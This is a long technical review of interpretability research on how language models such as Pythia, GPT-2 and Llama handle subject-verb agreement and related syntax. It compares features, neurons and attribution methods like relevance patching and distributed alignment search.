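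The 1-hop and 2-hop routes resemble the two pathways that Marks and colleagues described, one of which uses features that detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase. Those features could only enter the circuit if they also responded to number, so it makes sense that new autoencoders would find features at the same word that differ between singular and plural subjects. In the 11-token prompts, the important features were again all at the subject, at "that" or at the last word, and no route had three hops, so the subject's number apparently doesn't pass along the clause from word to word.

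The results are also mixed evidence on whether models have separate mechanisms for short and long distances. The routes share most of their noun features and many of their verb features, which favours a single mechanism with extra steps for longer distances. But 4:attn:429 matters only when words separate the subject and verb, and the 0-hop route has some verb features of its own in the layer 4 MLP block, so short-distance agreement in Pythia-70M is not just the long-distance mechanism with fewer steps.

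It is still unclear how an attention head picks out the subject. Solinsky and Pakhomov ablated, one at a time, the 1,024 features of an autoencoder for the query of the head in the last layer. The *query* is the vector at the current word that, together with a vector at each earlier word, sets the attention weights. Ablation cut the connection between 0:mlp:134 and 5:attn:966 by more than half for about 11.0% of the features and 11.6% of random directions. The features were no better than random directions at explaining where the head attends.

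As with the GPT-2 templates, word position alone could explain this. In every sentence with a gap, the subject is the second word and the first hop goes to the third. The last word is in the same place in every prompt of a set.

### Where some agreement errors come from

In "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should agree with "minister", and the 0-hop route correctly promotes a singular verb. But the 2-hop route also contributes a feature, 4:attn:429, that is active at every word of the relative clause when the main subject is plural. At "minister", it promotes a plural verb. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed this feature at the last word of such prompts, the preference for singular verbs rose, undoing much of the main subject's distracting effect.

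This is one of the more convincing results in the preprint because it explains a specific weakness and then reduces it. It also fits an asymmetry in the errors. The model has more trouble with "The lawyers that the minister" than with "The lawyer that the ministers", as one would expect if a plural noun produces a stronger signal than a singular one. Finlayson and colleagues had found a similar asymmetry in GPT-2 Medium, where a plural noun before the subject strongly affected the margins but a singular one had little effect.

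The finding applies to an attractor that comes before the subject and doesn't explain how the model handles one that comes after it, as in "The man that the dogs like".

### A feature that can change the verb but is not used for it

In sentences like "The men that the dog bites", Solinsky and Pakhomov found that the ordinary values of feature 4:mlp:961 varied with the grammatical number of "dog", not of "men". Setting the feature to a high value at the last word of these prompts strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs. From that result alone, it would have been natural to call it a plural-verb feature and include it in the circuit for agreement across a relative clause.

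Suppose, for example, that the feature has a value of 10 at "bites" whether the subject is "man" or "men". Setting it to 50 changes the verb because later parts of the model respond to it, but patching it from one prompt into the other replaces 10 with 10 and has no effect. A feature can therefore change the verb when set to an artificial value even if the model doesn't use it to make the verb agree with the subject. Patching in natural values tests whether the model does.

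This is a serious problem for studies that label a feature by turning it up and watching the output, but less so for patching between minimal pairs, where the values come from real prompts. The effect of 4:mlp:961 here would have been near zero under both the indirect-effect measure in the GPT-2 study and the sufficiency measure of Yao and colleagues. To avoid the mistake, Solinsky and Pakhomov test a feature's effect only if its ordinary values differ between singular and plural subjects.

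The model may well use 4:mlp:961 in other sentences. If the verb comes next in "The man that the dogs", the feature tracks the right noun, and it could be one of the layer 4 MLP features in the 0-hop route. It might even do harm in sentences with a gap, such as "The man that the dogs like", where its ordinary value should reflect the plural "dogs" and so push towards the wrong verb. Pairs that differ only in the main subject can't reveal this.

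### What a gradient search misses

A search can also miss a feature that the model uses. Solinsky and Pakhomov initially ranked possible patches by gradient, which estimates the effect of a very small change, and kept the top 60. On sentences with a gap between subject and verb, they found three plural-noun features in the first MLP block: 0:mlp:47, 0:mlp:134 and 0:mlp:829. On sentences with agreement within a relative clause, they found only 0:mlp:134. But when they patched the other two by their full amount in those sentences, both strongly favoured plural verbs.

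A feature can be left off a fixed list of 60 simply because others rank higher, so its gradient was not necessarily close to zero. Still, attribution patching has the same weakness in the earliest layers, so the location of the missed features is not surprising. Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients instead, so the problem should affect their circuits less.

The problem was worse in Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model from Meta. In both, the gradient screening missed important features of the embedding matrix, so Solinsky and Pakhomov had to patch all 16,384 features in Gemma and all 32,768 in Llama. When they patched every embedding feature in Pythia, they found nothing new. They report testing every feature only for the embeddings, so their hop circuits could lack features from other layers.

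### Is the singular a default?

Linguists call a distinction *privative* if one value has a mark and the other is just the absence of that mark. If number in a language model is privative, the model has a feature for plural nouns but none for singular nouns. In a binary system, the model would have a feature for each.

Solinsky and Pakhomov favour the privative account. In all three models, nearly all the embedding features that affect the verb are high for plural nouns. Among the features they list, the only exception is one in Llama, which has an effect of 0.32 within a relative clause. The table gives the strongest feature for each model. The first figure in each cell is the effect of lowering that feature on a plural subject, and the second is the effect of raising it on a singular subject.

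| Model | Feature | Across a relative clause | Across a prepositional phrase | Within a relative clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | we:97 | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.74 / 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B | we:533 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.47 / 0.25 | 1.10 / 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | we:440 | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

In Pythia and Gemma, making a plural subject act like a singular one is easier than the reverse. If B is +2 on singular prompts and −2 on plural ones, lowering feature we:97 across a relative clause raises B to about +0.6 on the plural prompt, so the model now prefers singular verbs. Raising the feature only reduces B to about +1.2 on the singular prompt. In Llama, raising the feature has the larger effect in every case, so this asymmetry doesn't hold for all language models.

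The asymmetry may not come from a default either. Pythia has eight plural features in its embeddings that matter for agreement across a relative clause. The effects of lowering each one separately add up to 3.6 times the full difference between singular and plural, while the effects of raising each one add up to only 0.8 times. This would happen if later layers needed several plural features together to treat a noun as plural, because losing any one would then have a large effect and gaining one would have little. This explanation fits Gemma less well, because a single feature dominates there and the asymmetry remains.

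Solinsky and Pakhomov see the smaller set of features in Gemma and Llama as a sign that larger models represent grammatical number more simply. The autoencoders may partly explain the difference. If Pythia's embedding autoencoder had 8,192 features, the size given for others of its type, it had 16 for each of the model's 512 dimensions. Llama's had 8 per dimension, and a dictionary that is smaller relative to the model has less room to split one plural feature into several.

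The shortage of singular features could also be a product of the method. Feature activations are mostly zero or positive. If the model stored grammatical number on a single axis, with plural nouns at one end and singular nouns at the other, the autoencoder could capture this with one plural feature and put the singular end into its constant term. It would then have no singular feature, even though the model represents singular and plural symmetrically.

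The two accounts differ on where words that have no grammatical number should fall on the axis. An adverb or a preposition should look like a singular noun if the code is privative, and lie somewhere between singular and plural if it is symmetrical. The preprint doesn't make this comparison, but Yao and colleagues did for the MLP activations in their Pythia-1B circuit. The activations at the subject are high for plural nouns, and about as low for singular nouns as for words that aren't nouns. This is better evidence for a privative code than the lack of singular features, and it doesn't depend on an autoencoder.

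*Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019) used another method to find a singular default in an LSTM. It split the network's word scores into contributions from particular words and contributions from the network's *intercepts*, which are constants that don't depend on the input. The test sentences had a prepositional phrase between subject and verb. With only the contribution of the intercepts in the gates, the model chose the singular verb almost every time, even when the subject was plural. With the subject's contribution but no interactions with those intercepts, it chose the right verb for nearly all plural subjects but only 61 to 73% of singular ones. The intercepts already favoured the singular, so the LSTM needed evidence from the subject to predict a plural verb.

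The higher margins for plural subjects in GPT-2 Medium seem instead to support plural verbs as the default, as Finlayson and colleagues suggested. They cite Jumelet and colleagues for the same finding in LSTMs, but that paper reports the opposite.

The two results can both be true, because a default for nouns differs from a general leaning towards one verb form. The plural verbs in the LSTM's test sentences occurred over five times as often in its training text as the singular ones, so the constants in its output layer were higher for plural verbs. But the constants in its gates favoured the singular. GPT-2 could have the same combination. A general leaning towards plural verb forms would explain its margins without showing how it represents nouns.

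Yao and colleagues report that early in training, after 256 and 512 steps, their Pythia models always favoured the singular verb, whatever the subject. This looks like a default too, but the models may just have learned that "is" is more common than "are", so it is weak evidence about how a trained model encodes nouns.

The privative account also doesn't describe all of Pythia-70M. Some features found with the 11-token prompts are high for singular nouns, and 2:attn:1119 is high after a singular subject. The unembedding matrix has one prominent feature for singular verbs and another for plural verbs. If the singular is unmarked anywhere, it is unmarked at the noun, and later parts of the model turn the absence of a plural mark into an active preference for singular verbs.

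Solinsky and Pakhomov cite research on human speakers that also treats the plural as the marked form, and suggest that the asymmetry comes from language rather than from the learner. The plural suffix can't be the direct cause in Pythia, because "dog" and "dogs" are separate tokens and the "-s" isn't visible to the model. A likelier cause is that English uses singular verbs after mass nouns ("water is"), names and whole clauses ("that he left is") as well as after singular count nouns. A model that detects plurals and otherwise predicts a singular verb would get all of these right without having to detect anything they have in common.

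## Are features needed, or are neurons sparse enough?

In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the model's agreement behaviour, but fewer than 100 features to explain most of it. They counted output coordinates as neurons. In a January 2026 paper for ICML, Arora and colleagues argued that agreement only looks diffuse because researchers had counted the wrong neurons, and that circuits of MLP activations can be about as small as circuits of features. Their evidence is good on the number of units but weaker on whether people can understand them, and it comes from larger and newer models than GPT-2 and Pythia.

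### The same four tasks with different units

Arora and colleagues reran the four agreement tasks on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they used 300 minimal pairs to find circuits and another 40 to test them. The score was the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. They ranked the units by estimated effect, kept the top *k*, mean-ablated the rest, and measured faithfulness and completeness for many values of *k*. They did this separately for three kinds of unit: MLP activations; the output coordinates of the MLP blocks, the attention and the residual stream; and the features of sparse autoencoders trained on those three outputs. The autoencoders came from a public collection, Llama Scope, and had eight features per dimension.

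With effects estimated by integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP output coordinates. The comparison is fair because both kinds of unit describe the same blocks in the same model. The result is surprising at first because each block has several times as many activations as output coordinates, so one might expect a circuit to need more of them.

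The likely reason is the nonlinearity. Suppose the residual stream has one signal that is 1 for nouns and another that is 1 for plural words. An MLP unit can compute

activation = max(0, noun + plural − 1)

which is 1 for "teachers" but 0 for "teacher" and for the plural verb "see". Now suppose the same axis also carried an unrelated signal that is 1 for capitalised words. The cutoff would apply to the sum of all three, and "Teacher" would get through as easily as "teachers". Training therefore has a reason to give a useful combination of signals an axis of its own.

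This reason no longer applies after the output matrix, which multiplies the unit's activation by a fixed vector with one entry per residual stream dimension and adds the result to the stream. This step doesn't favour vectors with only a few large entries. A circuit of MLP activations can keep the unit's effect by including one number, while a circuit of output coordinates may need thousands. Arora and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and a hundredfold difference is about what one would expect if it were right.

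They also found that a few MLP activations had very large estimated effects, which is why a short list is enough. The most important activations came from many different layers, whereas the most important MLP output coordinates were mostly in the last two layers. A circuit of output coordinates would therefore show little of how the model first recognises the subject's number.

### Relevance patching

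With integrated gradients, features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than MLP activations. Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap by estimating effects with *relevance patching* (RelP) instead. Farnoush Rezaei Jafari and colleagues developed this method at the same time and published it in August 2025 in *RelP*.

RelP first runs the model on the base prompt. It treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a factor and freezes that factor at its value in this run. The frozen model gives the same output on this prompt, but its slopes are simpler. One backward pass gives the slope of the score with respect to every activation. As in attribution patching, RelP then multiplies each slope by the difference between the activation's source and base values. RelP uses the frozen model only to compute slopes, and Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

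GPT-2 and Pythia use the GELU activation function, which multiplies its input z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose one MLP unit has an activation of 0 on "The teacher" and 4 on "The teachers". A second unit, in a later layer, takes this value minus 1 as its input, which is −1 on the singular prompt and 3 on the plural one. Its activations are −1 × 0.16 = −0.16 and 3 × 1.00 = 3.00. Let the score in favour of "are" equal the second unit's activation.

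The second unit is easy. Its activation changes by 3.15 (before rounding) and the slope is 1, so every method gives the right answer. The first unit acts on the score only through the second, so its true effect is also 3.15, but the estimates differ:

| Method | Patching plural into singular | Patching singular into plural |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | +3.15 | −3.15 |
| Attribution patching | −0.33 | −4.05 |
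| RelP | +0.63 | −3.99 |
| Integrated gradients (ten points) | +3.37 | −2.93 |

On the singular prompt, GELU's curve slopes slightly downwards at −1, so attribution patching gets the sign wrong. RelP uses the frozen factor 0.16 as the slope and gets 0.16 × 4, or 0.63, which has the right sign but is much too small. Integrated gradients does best, as expected with a single nonlinearity between the unit and the score.

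The argument for RelP is that ordinary slopes become noisy in deep networks. Normalisation is part of the problem. A transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each block, so a larger value in one place shrinks all the others, and ordinary slopes include this side effect. RelP excludes it by holding the rescaling factor fixed. Arora and colleagues also freeze the attention weights, but Jafari and colleagues don't.

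RelP needs one more rule for Llama because Llama's MLP blocks are *gated*, meaning each activation is the product of two numbers computed from the input. If the two numbers are 2 and 3, the activation is 6. Multiplying each number by its slope gives 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6, which add up to 12. RelP halves both results so that they add up to 6. GPT-2 and Pythia have no gates, so they don't need this rule.

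Integrated gradients took ten backward passes in the Llama experiment, and RelP took one. To check accuracy, Jafari and colleagues compared estimates with the results of exact patching on 100 prompts from the gift task that Wang and colleagues studied. The correlations for MLP outputs were as follows.

| Model | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 |
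| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 |

These are large improvements, but the test scored whole MLP outputs, summing the scores of their coordinates, and did not include integrated gradients. Attention outputs left much less room for improvement, and in GPT-2 Small RelP did slightly worse on them than attribution patching (0.962 against 0.979). Arora and colleagues found something similar on five other tasks, in a benchmark that tests methods for finding connections between whole heads and MLP blocks. RelP's average error in Llama was 0.08, the same as for one version of attribution patching, while two versions of integrated gradients had errors of 0.10 and 0.16.

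### Does the better estimate explain the gap?

Arora and colleagues changed both the units and the method, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. In their agreement experiment, Jafari and colleagues changed only the method and kept the model and autoencoders of Marks and colleagues, which helps separate the two effects. They left out the simple sentences, found circuits on 300 samples and tested them on 100 others.

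With RelP, the feature circuits were about as faithful as with integrated gradients and the neuron circuits were somewhat more faithful, but the two kinds of circuit still differed widely in size. The neurons appear to be output coordinates here too, so a better estimate alone doesn't make agreement look sparse in neurons. The choice of unit matters far more than the attribution method, which fits the hundredfold difference Arora and colleagues found before they introduced RelP.

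In Llama, the two changes together reduced the circuit to about 200 MLP activations, with near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on average over the four tasks. The completeness result is more informative because it means that when those 200 activations are set to their averages, the other MLP activations together contribute almost nothing to the choice of verb.

The number of distinct units is probably below 200, because the same unit at two token positions counts twice. For example, in the circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", unit 12056 of layer 19 is among the most important at the subject, the preposition and the last word.

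But the 200 activations explain only part of agreement. Arora and colleagues define these circuits so that only MLP activations can be ablated, which leaves the attention heads running. Faithfulness therefore measures the part of the verb preference that depends on the MLP blocks, and the circuit excludes the heads that carry the subject's number forward. The neuron circuits of Marks and colleagues also had to include attention outputs and the residual stream, so the difference between 1,500 and 200 doesn't measure how much sparser MLP activations are.

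The connections between the activations are also far from sparse. Starting from the 1,000 most important activations, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### The case for features

Features still perform slightly better in some of the other tests. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of MLP activations were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, but Arora and colleagues say only that the activation circuits "approach" the performance of features. They describe the result for Gemma-2-9B in similar terms. Using autoencoders with 65,000 features instead of 16,000 made little difference in the 2B model.

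A feature circuit also starts from fewer candidates. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), Gemma-2-2B has 239,616 MLP neurons, and a set of autoencoders for its residual stream has 425,984 features. But most features are inactive on both prompts of a pair, so only about 10,700 to 31,100 can have any estimated effect on a given example. A neuron's activation is rarely identical on both prompts, so nearly all neurons are candidates at tokens after the subject. The neuron circuits come close to the feature circuits even though they start from more candidates.

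Ordinary text doesn't come in minimal pairs, so Arora and colleagues repeated the search with only the original prompts, and measured each unit's value from zero instead of from its value on the other prompt. Circuits made of neurons (MLP activations) were considerably smaller than those made of the alternatives, including when the evaluation used zero ablation. This search is less specific to grammatical number, however. A unit that responds equally to "teacher" and "teachers" scores zero in a paired search, but if its value is 2 and its slope 0.3, it scores 0.6 in an unpaired one.

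The stronger case for features is that they are easier to understand. In Marks and colleagues' human ratings, the features most important for agreement scored about twice as high as the neurons, and the difference was even larger for the task about professors and nurses (81.5 against 36.0 out of 100). But the examples in their paper indicate that the rated neurons were coordinates of a layer's output too. The ratings therefore show that features are easier to interpret than arbitrary axes of that output, which few people would dispute, but not how interpretable MLP activations are.

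Arora and colleagues examined a circuit of 500 MLP activations for sentences with a prepositional phrase. They mostly found middle-layer units that respond to the grammatical number of nouns at the subject and the preposition, and late-layer units that respond to the grammatical number of verbs at the last word. The units at the preposition are reminiscent of the indirect route that Solinsky and Pakhomov found in Pythia-70M, where information about the subject's number first moves to the next word.

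Some of these units are easy to describe. Unit 4140 of layer 17, for example, has high values on plural nouns in several languages. Others are harder to describe. Unit 13476 of layer 30 is positive at the end of English phrases like "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural verbs and nouns in other languages. The automatic labels often describe the units poorly. The label for the positive side of unit 4140 is about words for "qualities or categories", and the unit's response to plurals became clear only from reading the passages.

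Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) make a more systematic comparison in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. A *transcoder* resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input. They examined 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many features are near-copies of single MLP neurons, with almost the same input and output directions. In late layers, these copies typically make up about half or more of all feature activations.

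They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. In the smallest pair, 9,800 features appeared in both, and 7,600 of those matched a neuron. This suggests that individual neurons already represent much of what a transcoder reliably finds, and that many of the transcoder's other features depend on chance.

An automated test measured how easily the passages that activate one unit can be told apart from those that activate other units. Neurons did about as well as features when the test used only each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably worse when it included weaker ones, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Features were also much better at detecting very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best feature and the best neuron for each of 1,500 common two-word phrases. The strongest activation was on the matching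 phrase for 75.6% of the features and almost none of the neurons.

Unlike a particular phrase, grammatical number matters in nearly every English sentence, so giving it dedicated units is a good use of a model's capacity. Agreement may therefore be one of the easier cases for neurons, and good results on it don't show that neurons would do as well on rarer distinctions. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test agreement or use human raters.

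### What carries over to GPT-2 and Pythia

The argument about the output matrix applies directly to GPT-2 and Pythia, since both apply GELU to each MLP unit separately. It casts doubt on any estimate that relies on output coordinates to measure how widely knowledge of agreement is spread within these models. This includes the counts by Marks and colleagues for Pythia-70M and by Mueller and colleagues for GPT-2 Medium.

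MLP activations may compare less favourably with features in GPT-2 and Pythia than in Llama. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated blocks, which GPT-2 and Pythia lack, may allow a model to represent more features without losing sparsity. A gated unit can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the two directions as separate features. GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU, which never goes below about −0.17, so each unit has only one useful direction.

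Size could matter as well. Pythia-70M has 12,288 MLP activations at each position, about a twentieth of the number in Gemma-2-2B, so it may have to use the same units for several purposes. The early layers may also be a weak point, because Shabalin and Piotrowski found few features there that match a single neuron, and Pythia-70M detects plural nouns in its first MLP block.

Repeating the original comparison with MLP activations in place of output coordinates would settle the matter for Pythia-70M, and it would take little work because the autoencoders, sentences and code are all public. Yao and colleagues built an agreement circuit in the larger Pythia-1B from one attention head and 18 MLP activations, which is some direct evidence that MLP activations can be sparse without gates.

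## Reflexives, polarity items and filler-gap sentences

An early word in an English sentence can limit what comes later. Subject-verb agreement is one example, and researchers have looked for the parts of GPT-2 and Pythia that handle three others: reflexives, polarity items and filler-gap sentences.

| Construction | Prompt | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronoun | The **consultants** that the parents loved doubted | themselves |
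| | The **consultant** that the parents loved doubted | himself or herself |
| Negative polarity item | **No** athlete that loved the ministers has landed | any |
| | **The** athlete that loved the ministers has landed | some |
| Filler-gap dependency | My friend reported **who** the uncle forged the painting with the help of | a full stop |
| | My friend reported **that** the uncle forged the painting with the help of | him |

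A *reflexive pronoun* has to match the noun it refers to, so the model needs the noun's number, as it does for subject-verb agreement. A *negative polarity item* is a word such as "any" or "ever" that needs a suitable context, for example a negation or a question. In a *filler-gap dependency*, a word or phrase (the filler) appears early in the sentence and leaves a gap where it would normally be. In "I know who she won with the help of", "who" is the person who helped, so "him" can't follow "with the help of".

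Many kinds of filler-gap sentences seem to rely on the same few attention heads in Pythia, but polarity items show no such common mechanism. Much of the evidence comes from methods that train a mask or a direction on the model's activations, and these methods can produce effects that the model never produces on its own.

### Circuit probing in GPT-2

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick introduced *circuit probing* in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*. The method starts from a guess about what an attention or MLP block computes, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. It then trains a *mask* that keeps some of the block's units (columns of its weight matrices) and switches off the rest, without changing the weights.

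If the guess is right, some subset of the units should write similar vectors for all singular subjects and clearly different ones for plural subjects. Training therefore compares the masked block's outputs on a batch of sentences. Let s(i, j) be the cosine similarity of the outputs for sentences i and j, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Each sentence gets the score

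share(i) = (sum of e^s(i, j) over other sentences j with the same number) / (sum of e^s(i, k) over all other sentences k)

and training minimises

−(average share) + λ × (number of units kept)

With two singular and two plural sentences, each share is 1/3 if all the similarities are 0, and rises to 0.79 if the outputs for singular and plural sentences point in opposite directions. The second term favours small circuits. The mask's values begin as fractions, and training gradually pushes them to 0 or 1.

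Like a probe's, this objective doesn't depend on the words the model predicts, so the real test is the ablation. Lepori and colleagues switched off only the circuit and checked whether the model still preferred the right form of "is" or "are". For reflexives, they compared "themselves" with "himself" and with "herself". As a control, they switched off five random sets of units outside the circuit, each the same size as the circuit. They trained the masks on sentences with one distracting noun, and also tested them on sentences with two, such as "the books by the architects next to the executives".

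In GPT-2 Small, the clearest effect for both agreement and reflexives was in the attention block of layer 6, counting from 0. Removing the circuit substantially lowered accuracy on sentences with one or two distractors, while removing the random sets did not lower it. The model still produced sensible continuations without the circuit. Before the removal, its 15 most likely next tokens after "The surgeons behind the dancer" included "were", "are" and "have". Afterwards, "are" and "have" were no longer among them, and "was" and "is" ranked above "were".

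Heads 0, 3 and 7 of layer 6 seemed to matter most for both constructions. Head 6.0 is also one of the twelve heads in Africa's circuit for the simplest prompts, which was found using a different method and different sentences.

The two circuits share few units, however, even though both have to supply the number of an earlier noun. GPT-2 may use separate units for verbs and pronouns. But the size penalty also encourages the search to drop any unit that duplicates another, so two searches for the same circuit might keep different units. Bayat Makou and colleagues saw this kind of variation when they repeated their searches in Pythia. The overlap between two agreement circuits trained on different random samples would give a baseline for judging the overlap here.

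A more direct test would be to remove the reflexive circuit and measure agreement. Lepori and colleagues did something similar in a toy model trained on two arithmetic tasks. After they removed a circuit that only the first task needed, accuracy was 3.2% on that task and 28.1% on the other.

In GPT-2 Medium, the researchers found a reflexive circuit in the attention block of layer 7 but no agreement circuit. Ablation reduced agreement only slightly, at layers 7 and 18. They suggest that several blocks may compute the subject's number redundantly, so failing to find an agreement circuit is weak evidence that the model lacks one.

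They also searched for units that encode a noun's number at the noun itself, training the mask on the last noun in phrases like "the farmer near the parents", which is never the subject. The circuit was in the first MLP block of GPT-2 Small and the second of GPT-2 Medium, and removing it reduced subject-verb agreement accuracy to near chance. The same early units therefore seem to encode a noun's number whatever its role in the sentence. This is consistent with the plural-noun features in the first MLP block of Pythia-70M.

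### Swapping a single direction

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, trains a direction instead of a mask. Let h(base) and h(source) be the activation vectors at the same place on two prompts, and let **a** be a vector of length 1. The patched activation is

h′ = h(base) + [a · h(source) − a · h(base)] a

This gives the base activation the source's value along **a** and leaves everything at right angles to **a** alone. Suppose h(base) is (1, 3), h(source) is (7, 1) and **a** is (0.6, 0.8). The values along **a** are 3 for the base and 5 for the source, so

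h′ = (1, 3) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 4.6)

The value along **a** is now 5. The value along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is still −1, although the source has 5 there. If **a** encodes grammatical number and the perpendicular direction encodes, say, the noun's topic, the patch has changed the number and kept the topic.

Training looks for the **a** that minimises

−(sum over prompt pairs of log p(the source's next word | base prompt, patched))

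while the model stays frozen. Unlike a probe, DAS learns to change the output.

The mapping from activations to grammatical variables must be restricted somehow, even if a single direction may look like a crude model of such a variable. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. Allowing only linear mappings may lose little in practice. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly.

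### DAS and its rivals on 29 tasks

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared DAS with six other ways of choosing a direction in Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their 29 tasks include agreement, reflexives, polarity items and filler-gap sentences. They converted 28 of the tasks from the SyntaxGym benchmark into templates that generate pairs of grammatical prompts. They gave each method 400 training and 100 test examples per task.

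The score is the change in log odds between the two next words. A patch that moves a model from +3 in favour of "is" to −3 scores 6. For each layer they took the word position with the largest average effect, and then averaged over layers. The results for Pythia-1B are typical of the larger models:

| Method | Direction | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Trained to change the output | 10.74 | 3.34 |
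| Linear probe | Best separates the two classes | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference in means | From one class average to the other | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| k-means | Between the centres of two clusters | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| PCA | Greatest variance | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| LDA | Difference in means, adjusted for covariance | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Random | None | 0.03 | 0.04 |

DAS wins by a wide margin on raw effect. An effect of 10.74 means that the patch multiplies the odds by about 46,000.

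The selectivity column corrects for effects that DAS can produce even when the model has no mechanism for the task. Each task has a control version that replaces the correct next words with "dog" and "give". In the gender task, for example, "dog" replaces "he" and "give" replaces "she". No model has a mechanism for this, so any effect on the control task must come from the method. Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control, computed at each place before averaging. The linear probe has higher selectivity than DAS in every Pythia model from 160M up.

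DAS also had an effect in Pythia-1B before any training, when the model had not yet learned any grammar. The size of a DAS effect therefore reflects both how easily intervening at a given location can steer the model and what the model does there without intervention.

### Finding a mechanism or creating one

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how intervening on a direction can change a model's output even when that direction is not part of any mechanism. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. Changing the subject from singular to plural moves the first coordinate from 0 to 4, but no later part of the model uses it. Later parts use the second coordinate, but it is 0 on both prompts. Copying the whole activation from one prompt to the other therefore has no effect on the verb.

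Now patch along the diagonal, **a** = (0.71, 0.71). The difference between the prompts along **a** is 2.83, so the patched activation is

(0, 0) + 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71) = (2, 2)

The second coordinate has changed from 0 to 2, which may change the verb. The direction is sensitive to number because it includes a coordinate that has no effect on the model's output, and it affects the output through another coordinate that is normally inactive. DAS optimizes for directions that change the output, so it favors this one.

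Makelov and colleagues found a real case in the gift task that Wang and colleagues had studied. DAS produced a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of a name, although the layer contributes almost nothing to the known circuit. They find it implausible that the layer instead holds two representations that cancel out, because this would have to happen in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a circuit. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) report in *Whose Effect Is It?* that Wu and colleagues dispute Makelov and colleagues' interpretation.

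The example suggests a simple control: also copying the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz compare every learned direction with this control because it involves no training. The comparison is useful even when the model does use the activation. Suppose the two prompts again differ by (4, 0), but the score is now the sum of the two coordinates. Copying the whole activation changes the score by 4. Patching along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes it by 4.83, because this leaves out a remainder that would have moved the score back by 0.83. Patching the direction has a larger effect than copying the whole activation, even though the direction doesn't represent number any better.

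On the tasks in CausalGym, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as copying the whole activation. In six models of up to about a billion parameters, Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the two methods at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region that the change in the prompt could affect. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, DAS had an effect although copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even in the most favourable of the contexts they tried. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the entire prompt.

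Much of the excess comes from changes in attention. Patching along a learned direction can make the last word attend more to the patched position than it does on either original prompt. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the attention weights fixed, 58% of DAS's summed excess disappeared, while the effect of copying whole activations retained 90% of its size.

For agreement, they also tested a less damaging explanation for the excess. CausalGym's agreement pairs often change the noun as well as its number ("senators" against "minister"). If the change of noun pushed the model back towards the original verb, copying the whole activation would understate the effect of number, and a larger DAS effect could be correct. But with pairs that changed only the number, DAS still exceeded the effect of copying the whole activation in all 84 combinations of model and task. They measured this at the last activation,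 where copying everything is the same as changing the whole prompt. Training DAS to match the full effect, instead of rewarding ever larger changes, brought it to within about 3% there, so the excess comes mostly from the training objective.

Circuit probing is less exposed to this objection. Its mask can also produce a neat separation that the complete block doesn't have, but the final test only removes units from the model, so it can't succeed by activating a dormant pathway. The method's weakness is its reliance on zero ablation, although the random sets are a partial safeguard.

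### How Pythia-1B learns the two harder constructions

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts used DAS to follow two tasks through the training of Pythia-1B. In the finished model, the negation in "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" passes through several words before the model predicts the polarity item "any". A patch works at "that" in the early layers, at "has" in the middle layers, and finally at "landed", where the model makes the prediction. This resembles the indirect route for number in Pythia-70M, which also passes through "that" after the subject.

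The intermediate words became important one after another. At training step 1,000, patches worked at the word that differs between the prompts and at the main verb. They also worked at "has" by step 2,000 and at "that" by step 3,000. The filler-gap task took longer. By step 2,000, patches worked at the filler ("who"), the following "the" and the last word, but they worked at the main verb only after step 10,000. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts conclude that the model first learns a direct route from the early word to the prediction, then adds intermediate steps in distinct stages.

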